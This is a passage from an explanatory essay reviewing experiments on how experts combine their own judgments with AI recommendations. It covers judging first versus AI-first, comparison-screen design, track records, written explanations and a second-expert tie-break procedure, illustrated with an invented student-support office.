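On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, the expert-first group was 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, and the AI-first group was 62% accurate. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Deciding first therefore gained 4 points when the AI was wrong (*g*) and lost 2 when it was right (*l*). With those values, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are too small and uncertain to make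 "a third" a general rule. In the invented office, where the system is right about 85% of students, *g* would have to be almost six times as large as *l* for deciding first to help.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, came closest to testing a joint reveal. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customized for diagnosis. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other wrote down answers first, then received the AI's opinion and a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both.

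The physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards, which shows that the AI helped. It doesn't show that answering first helped, because the group that saw the AI first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%. It also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the group that answered first. The time difference became significant, at 631 versus 723 seconds, after the researchers removed six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure.

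The AI's judgment wasn't independent either. The physicians pasted their answers into the same message as the case, and the AI seems to have used them despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. Much of the agreement on a joint screen could therefore come from the AI repeating the physician's opinion. An office can avoid this by running the system on a student's file and storing the recommendation before the system receives the adviser's answer.

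### What happened when the AI failed

If deciding first helps mainly when the AI is wrong, it should be most valuable when the AI breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The others gave an answer and a confidence rating first, then saw the recommendation and could revise both.

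The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero in the final block. In that block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' final accuracy fell as the AI's did, from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI, which happened on 48% of recordings in the judge-first group and 35% in the AI-first group.

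Participants hadn't become worse at listening. Their unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly across the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy with the AI, because they were giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Repeatedly writing down an answer and then seeing a supposedly excellent system contradict it could make that doubt worse.

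Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, reported the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

The participants were less experienced than most experts who would take part in a handover. Final-year students made up 37.5% of the sample, and almost half of all participants had no professional experience. The system's accuracy also fell abruptly, from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might get worse slowly or only for some patients. The mismatched pictures appeared in the same block as the 0% accuracy, so nobody can separate their effects.

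Everyone heard the same ten recordings in a given block, and the blocks always came in the same order, so harder recordings or tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Unassisted accuracy stayed steady, however, so these are unlikely to be the main cause. The 12.5-point gap between the groups in the last block is less certain, because with 24 people in each group, the reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

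The veterinary radiologists almost never changed their first answer, whereas these participants changed theirs too often. Confidence may explain part of the difference, since the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis of 27 people, that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. If an office makes its advisers decide first, some could therefore hold to their answers too firmly while others give them up too easily.

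### Collecting first judgments for a handover

Judging first can give an office the evidence it needs to decide what to hand over, even when it doesn't improve the final decision. In the heart-sound experiment, the researchers could see from the first answers that people's unassisted accuracy had held steady while the AI's collapsed. They had no unassisted answers from the AI-first group, so they can't separate people's own mistakes from those the AI caused using that group's final answers alone.

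A pathology experiment shows how much an average can hide. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a working system whose estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and far off for the rest.

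With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate is above or below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched sides of the threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, while 38, or about 7% of all the assisted estimates, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The average error alone would not have revealed this harm.

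In their final estimates, experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own, averaging 0.44 compared with 0.55. With the countdown running, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The 7% figure is a share of all consultations, including those where the AI was right, so the risk of giving in to a wrong recommendation is higher. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so ordinary inconsistency could account for some of the 7%. An expert who says 24% one week and 26% two weeks later would cross the threshold even without the AI's influence. All the experts worked alone first and with the AI second, so the experiment doesn't compare different orders, but it does show what can be learned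 about the AI's effect from a record of the expert's independent judgment.

If the interface asks people why they changed their minds, the record can also include their reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms first, then reassessed them with an AI and gave a reason for each change. When they changed the rating, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said that they trusted it more than their first impression. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. In the student-support office, a changed judgment would be a reason to show the adviser what she missed, while an increase in confidence alone would be a reason to check whether the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

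An adviser who knows she will see the AI's recommendation right after giving her first answer may answer carelessly, which would make the system look better by comparison than it is. Her answers can also become less independent over time. The heart-sound participants' confidence dropped after earlier encounters with the AI, even before they saw its recommendation for the current recording. A silent trial avoids both problems and gives the cleanest comparison between her and the system, but it can't show how she would respond to the system's advice.

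Once recommendations are visible, the office needs to decide which cases advisers must judge before seeing the AI's answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment in which people solved brain teasers with ChatGPT, let participants skip the unassisted attempt, on the principle that a nudge should be easy to avoid. Allowing this during a handover would distort the record, because advisers would probably skip the students they found hardest, the cases where the office most needs to know whether the adviser or the AI judges better.

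It would be fairer for the software to choose at random which cases the expert judges before seeing the AI's recommendation, though nobody seems to have tested this in a handover. An adviser with forty students to see in a day might have to judge eight of them first, and see the recommendation immediately for the rest. The software would lock her first answer and store any revision separately, so that the original remained available for comparison.

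## What should the comparison screen show?

Once the adviser has locked in her answer about Daniel, the software can show her the system's. The simplest screen would read "You: no call. System: call." She would learn that one of them is wrong, but not which. To help her work that out, designers have proposed adding many things, such as a probability, a track record or a written explanation. Each takes time to read, and in experiments several of them led people to follow the AI more often without helping them notice its mistakes.

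### Two judgments on one scale

The screen should show the adviser's and the AI's estimates of Daniel's risk of dropping out as percentages, so that she can see how far apart they are. "He'll probably be fine" is hard to compare with "52%". If both recommend a call at 40%, estimates of 39% and 41% lead to opposite verdicts but hardly differ, while 5% and 90% suggest that one side has missed something important. The screen should also show both verdicts, because a student at high risk of leaving doesn't always need a call.

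Percentages also let the office score both sides the same way. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between an estimate and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all cases. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Daniel drops out, the adviser's estimate of 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the system's 52% scores 0.23. If he stays, they score 0.09 and 0.27. Because a call can change whether he stays, the panel still decides whose verdict was right.

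Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used this kind of scale in an online experiment where 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People working alone had an average Brier score of 0.200. Those who also saw the AI's percentage averaged 0.173, slightly better than the AI's own 0.178, but the differences between the experiment's five groups could easily have been due to chance. Everyone used the same slider, so the experiment can't show whether a common scale improves decisions. The reason to use one is that the office can't measure the gap between two judgments without it.

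### The evidence behind each judgment

People value evidence they can inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The screen showed the verdict and the AI's certainty, and participants could click to see the two documents the AI had used. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

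Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

In an early version of the task, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people consider the AI's output. Relying on the documents instead of the AI was inconvenient for the experiment, but it would often be a good habit in an adviser.

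The screen should show the evidence directly. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked on the sources behind a language model's answer only 22–28% of the time, so Daniel's attendance figures should appear beside the recommendation, not behind a link to the registry. Unlike the participants, who had no evidence of their own to add, the adviser has spoken to Daniel. If she enters her main reason along with her verdict, the screen can show the information behind both the recommendation and her verdict.

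### Probability, overall accuracy and past record

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang et al. (2026) argue that physicians should see how an AI system performed on earlier cases like the current one, and that its overall accuracy, the number buyers most often hear, doesn't improve decisions. They draw on an experiment with 272 participants.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) appear to describe the same experiment in *Beyond Predictions*. The number of participants and the five conditions match, and all four of the earlier paper's researchers also worked on the later one. The participants were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was correct for 80% of them. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

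| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following wrong advice when the signal was low | Odds of following wrong advice when the signal was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Recommendation and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
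| Recommendation, overall accuracy and record on similar people | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The last two columns cover the eight people the AI got wrong, and compare each group's odds of following the AI with the recommendation-only group's. The "signal" is the AI's confidence or its record on similar people. The researchers chose the cases so that the signal was suitably low for half of the errors and misleadingly high for the other half.

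Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its record on similar people did significantly better than people with no AI. Wang is right that the record helped and the overall figure didn't, but the ordinary confidence display helped at least as much as the record. The gains were small, at about 33 correct answers out of 40, compared with 31 for people with no AI.

An overall accuracy of 80% is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones. Showing it still raised people's odds of following the AI by 31%, compared with showing only the recommendations.

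People followed fewer wrong recommendations when the displayed confidence or record on similar cases was low, but when it was high, they followed more than people who saw no such number. Wang describes the record as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", but the earlier paper's figures suggest otherwise. The record seems to have done less harm than the confidence display in those cases, though that difference could be chance. The value of either number depends on how often it is high when the system is wrong, which the office can measure in a silent trial.

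A language model's answer contains many separate claims, so a designer could show a probability for each. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw it for each step of the reasoning, a third saw it for each word, as shading, and a fourth didn't see it at all.

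People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw none. Those who saw it for each step opened the AI's source links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and ran fewer web searches. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The displays also differed in how they calculated and drew uncertainty, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone. Still, they don't support shading every word of Daniel's profile, and they raise some concern that a detailed display would replace the adviser's own checks.

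### What counts as a similar case

To find similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a *decision tree*, to predict when the AI would be wrong. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions about attributes such as age and working hours. Two people counted as similar if they ended up in the same final group, and the screen showed the share of that group whom the AI had judged correctly. The tree predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, so the groups were a rough guide.

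Similarity can also mean closeness to the data that the system learned from. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed people a reliability score based on this closeness, calculated by comparing a model's internal processing of a new skin photograph with its processing of training photographs. In one example, the model scored a photograph at 98 out of 100 for melanoma, but the reliability score was only 11. Closeness to the training data doesn't show how often the system has been right about similar cases. It may have seen thousands of students like Daniel and often been wrong about them. An adviser couldn't tell from a label such as "similar students: 90%" which kind of similarity it meant.

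Small groups make a track record misleading. The tree in the income experiment had 517 nodes, about 260 of which were final groups. This was feasible because the researchers had data on almost 200,000 people. With the same number of groups, a university with 2,000 past cases would average fewer than eight students per group.

Suppose the student-support system is right 80% of the time for every kind of student, and the office sorts its past cases into 50 groups of five. The chance that all five recommendations in a group are correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so around 16 groups would have a perfect record by luck. About three groups would have two or fewer correct. An adviser would see "100%" for some students and "40%" for others, even though the system was equally accurate for all of them.

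The screen should therefore show the counts. With a standard 95% interval, a record of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 98%, while 90 out of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%. The office can also adjust each group's record towards the overall average, with smaller groups adjusted more, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the system was right about *k* of *n* similar students and has an overall accuracy of *p*, the adjusted record is (*k* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of cases the overall average counts as. With *p* at 85% and *m* at 20, a record of 5 out of 5 becomes 88%, and 2 out of 5 becomes 76%.

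The past cases must also be ones the system wasn't trained on, because training cases would overstate its accuracy. The AI in the income experiment was 90% accurate on its training data but 80% on new people.

### Known weaknesses

Designers can describe some of a system's weaknesses in advance. Ventura and colleagues tested whether knowing about such weaknesses helps people judge how far to trust an AI. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK rated their trust in an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, or saw no examples.

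Learning about the weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on trust in individual cases, and no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The researchers conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%.

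That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the cases. The AI's accuracy varied from one set to another, so the gap between trust and accuracy would have varied even if everyone had trusted the AI equally. The figures for the trust ratings themselves were much closer, at 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. They never found out which diagnoses were correct, so they had little to learn from. An office that wants its advisers to learn where the system fails should show them the panel's rulings.

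Listing the system's weaknesses in a training session may be a weak safeguard, but a warning could still help when it applies to the student on the screen. For example, an adviser can act on "This estimate does not include your conversation of 25 November", whereas "The system may lack relevant information" would apply to every student. This is a design suggestion that the skin-lesion study didn't test.

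### Written explanations

A language model can explain any recommendation in fluent prose. Whether the explanation helps seems to depend on the task, based on three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, whose participants were all university students with backgrounds in science and technology.

In the first experiment, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced a specialized model.

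| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Some of the extra confidence may have come simply from considering the puzzle a third time, since no group did so without an explanation.

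The researchers also told participants that the AI had been about 76% accurate. This was a rough summary of two models that had scored 87.9% and 62.5% in testing, so it didn't describe either one. An office that quotes a single accuracy figure for all its students could mislead advisers in the same way.

The second experiment compared displays for the same kind of puzzle. It had 100 participants in five groups, and the AI was right about six of the ten puzzles. People working alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups with an AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a paragraph, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each possible answer made no significant difference compared with showing only the AI's answer.

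People who saw the probabilities found the correct answer to 37.5% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 16.2% for those who read a paragraph. With 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but the probabilities contained information that people weren't fully using. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was far enough ahead of its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. They worked this out afterwards from the same group's answers, so a new group might not do as well.

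The third experiment gave different results. Eighty people answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right about six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
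| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI-written explanations helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. But when the AI was wrong, they were still wrong more than half the time. The probabilities were less useful than for the puzzles, partly because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

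The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, though the models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments. Another possible reason is that the answer to an LSAT question follows from a passage, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. Readers can check in Daniel's file that he missed nine seminars, but not that he will drop out.

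*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the adviser's. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether secondary-school students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

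None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but the increase was statistically clear only for the neutral version. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. On the student task, the AI was right only about two-thirds of the time, so following it more often was risky.

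A short, neutral explanation is probably enough for the adviser, as long as each claim leads to an entry she can check, as in a written profile.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) questions whether the screen should show a recommendation at all. It compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most software that explains its recommendations works like Bluster, because it provides reasons for its own answer and little help with any other.

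Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. In a sketch of a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while the asymmetry, itchiness and recent change in colour count against it. The doctor can then explore the other two diagnoses.

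The proposal rests on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. An adviser with forty students to see could use it only for the difficult cases. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

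Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, carried out the first controlled test. They used a measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a piece of evidence *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ],

which compares how common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose that 60% of students who needed a call had missed most of their seminars, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, so the absences support a call. If 50% of the students who needed a call had paid their fees, compared with 80% of the others, the weight is about −0.5, so payment counts against one. In its simplest form, the method adds the weights together as if the pieces of evidence were unrelated. Missed seminars and fewer logins often go together, so adding both could count the same problem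 twice.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The second group had better Brier scores (0.267 compared with 0.290) and took about the same time. When the AI was wrong, their answers matched its prediction 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the group that saw the prediction. When the AI was right, their answers differed from its prediction 24% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group.

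The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. If the same rates of overreliance and underreliance applied in the invented office, where the system is right about 85 students in 100, hiding its recommendations would prevent about three cases of overreliance per 100 students and cause between five and six of underreliance. These numbers are only a rough warning, because judging house prices differs greatly from supporting students, but a method that improves decisions made with a poor system could make them worse when the system is good.

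Showing evidence without a recommendation can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, while "high" had strong evidence against it. Everyone who saw that display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

In the income experiment, Kornowicz found no benefit from offering evidence without a recommendation. The 91 people in this group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Their average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of the five groups, though the differences weren't significant. They took 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 for those who saw only the AI's percentage. Only 63% opened the evidence in every round.

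When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those with the buttons mentioned an average of 1.6 of the stranger's characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people working alone. The participants with the buttons may have let the AI's summary replace their own reading of the case, even without a recommendation. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start, which may partly explain why their results differed. The scores are also very noisy, with only four cases per person.

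*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, which Miller co-wrote, tested the method on word puzzles in which people judged whether a theme was present. Recommendations made people more willing to say yes but no more accurate overall. The researchers measured this willingness with the *decision criterion*, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Here *H* is how often people correctly say yes, *F* is how often they wrongly say yes, and *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A lower *c* means people need less evidence to say yes.

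Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations lowered it by 0.21, so adding the tools didn't remove the recommendation's influence. With the tools alone, the criterion fell by 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. The paper doesn't directly test the difference between 0.09 and 0.19, so it gives only modest support for removing recommendations. Miller co-wrote both of the studies with favourable results, and Kornowicz's independent study had no favourable results.

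An office comparing its advisers with the system can't leave out the recommendation, but it can still show the evidence against it as well as for it. The evidence should appear after the adviser has recorded her own judgment, because a list of what the AI weighed for each verdict could easily reveal its recommendation.

### One student, field by field

Nobody has tested the following screen as a whole. It applies the results above to Daniel, using invented details. His adviser has spoken to him, corrected the entry about his night job and recorded her decision. Only then does the software show her this:

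| Field | Adviser | System |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No call | Call |
| Risk of dropping out (call at 40% or more) | 30% | 52% |
| Evidence for a call | Missed 9 of 12 morning seminars | Missed 9 of 12 morning seminars; logins down by half since October |
| Evidence against a call | Told her on 25 November that he is catching up with recorded lectures | Fees paid; passed every module last year |
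| Not included | No comment on logins | What he said about the recordings |
| Recent correction | – | "Works nights" changed to "no" on 25 November; the estimate was 31% before |
| Record on similar students | – | The panel agreed with 9 of its 12 "call" recommendations for full-time students who had missed over half their seminars |

*Verdict and risk.* The adviser and the system disagree about Daniel's risk as well as whether to call him, so they are probably working from different information. If she had also put his risk at 52%, the disagreement would be about whether a call would help him. The label includes the 40% threshold to show that 52% is only moderately above it. The screen must make clear that 52% is Daniel's risk, not the chance that the recommendation is right.

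*Evidence and what it leaves out.* The adviser and the system have both taken the missed seminars into account, but only the adviser knows about the recordings and only the system has used the logins. Each entry would open the underlying record on the same page. The system's column includes evidence against its recommendation, which a screen modelled on Bluster would omit.

The adviser can see that the system's estimate depends heavily on a recent correction she made based on something she learned from Daniel, and can check that she entered it correctly.

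*Record on similar students.* The screen counts only "call" recommendations because the system recommended a call for Daniel, and it might be much better or worse at identifying students who don't need one. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, since 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%. The adviser's record would be equally relevant, but the office can show it only if it keeps an operator model.

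The screen leaves out the system's overall accuracy of 85%, because it would be the same for every student. It also has no paragraph arguing for a call, since the evidence entries already give the reasons in a form the adviser can check.

The adviser can now see a conflict that she would miss if she read only one column. Daniel says he is catching up with recorded lectures, but he has been logging in half as often to the course website, where the recordings are kept. She could check the site's viewing log to see whether he has opened them. He may have downloaded several at once, in which case the fall in logins means little. If he hasn't opened any since October, she no longer has her main reason for not calling him.

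## Who should decide when the expert and the AI disagree?

Suppose the viewing log shows that Daniel opened two of the recorded lectures but watched only ten minutes of each. That could support both the adviser's judgment and the system's recommendation, and somebody still has to decide whether he gets a call.

Usually, the adviser decides after seeing the system's recommendation. The office could instead follow the system's recommendation, ask a second adviser to break the tie, or side with whichever has the better record on that kind of student. When the adviser and the system agree, all four rules nearly always lead to the same decision. In the invented table of 200 students, the choice of rule therefore matters for the 50 on whom they disagreed. The system was right on 30 of those students and the adviser on 20.

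### A second expert breaks the tie

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten datasets from earlier studies rather than running it live. The datasets contained over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Some were dermatologists or endoscopists making diagnoses, while others were online participants who looked for deepfakes and fake hotel reviews or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided, added the AI's answer and counted how often the procedure would have been right. They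 compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tie-break procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. In four datasets, the difference could be due to chance. The pooled figure may slightly overstate the gain, because rearrest predictions by laypeople made up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases and showed one of the largest gains. The unweighted average of the ten differences is about 3.4 points.

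Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations of the AI's advice. The tie-break procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three losses were on the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was barely better than chance.

The procedure's advantage comes from how it settles disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. In about 13, the person was right and the AI was wrong.

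| Who settles it | AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | Settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | Adopts the AI's answer in 34%, or 7 cases | Keeps the correct answer in 80%, or 10 cases | 17 or 18 |
| Second person, judging alone | Agrees with the AI in 71%, or 15 cases | Rejects the AI's answer in 47%, or 6 cases | 21 |

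People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice. The second person had no earlier answer to defend. For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing groups with and without advice, so the percentages are estimates.

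### Working through the formula

Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The terms cover the three ways to reach a correct answer: the first person and the AI are both right; both people are right and the AI is wrong; or the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong.

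With *h* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.80, the terms are 0.60, 0.1125 and 0.15, which add up to 0.8625. The office would need a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, which would happen in *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a* = 35% of cases.

For ordinary advice, the first person's responses replace the second person's judgment. At the rates in the table, accuracy is 0.60 + (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.34) = 0.788, or 78.8%. This is higher than the person's accuracy alone (75%) but lower than the AI's (80%). An office whose advisers responded to advice in this way would get more decisions right by letting the AI decide.

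The 86% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the second person is right in 75% of disputed cases. In the datasets, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, because people and AIs tend to make mistakes on the same cases. At those rates, the procedure's accuracy falls to about 81%, barely better than the AI alone.

Even with independent errors, a tie-breaker can't always improve on a strong AI. The formula exceeds *a* only if the AI's odds of being right, *a*/(1 − *a*), are less than the square of a person's odds, *h*/(1 − *h*). People who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1, so the AI's odds must be below 9 to 1, an accuracy below 90%. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the same group tested the procedure on six datasets, and it was less accurate than the AI alone on all of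 them. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, though, while using 28–44% fewer human judgments.

### Why people make poor use of advice

An adviser could reject good advice because she can't tell it from bad advice, or because she is reluctant to take any. Berger and colleagues separated these causes with signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise. When advice contradicts people, *H* is how often they adopt it if it is correct, and *F* is how often they adopt it if it is wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), with *z* defined as in the word-puzzle experiment. The decision criterion from that experiment, *c*, here calculated from *H* and *F*, measures their reluctance and is positive when they tend to refuse advice.

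With *H* at 0.34 and *F* at 0.20, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63, so people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they refused most of it. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment were similarly weak at telling them apart. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The AI was right three times in four, so overriding at random would have rejected correct advice three-quarters of the time.

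In the worked example, being more willing to listen would raise the advisers' accuracy from 78.8% to about 81%, if *d′* stayed at 0.43 and they chose the best possible level of reluctance. That is roughly what the second person achieves at the observed rates. However, they would have to adopt about 81% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 68% of the wrong advice. They would then do very badly if the system broke down, as the AI did in the heart-sound experiment.

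The remedy also depends on the task. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have gained a lot by taking more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. There, they could have matched the tie-break procedure only by becoming much better at telling good advice from bad. Explaining the AI's advice did not clearly improve that ability overall.

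The opposite problem can occur when an AI is much better than the people it advises. If an adviser never overrules the system, the office is paying her only to approve its decisions. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

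### What the second expert costs and misses

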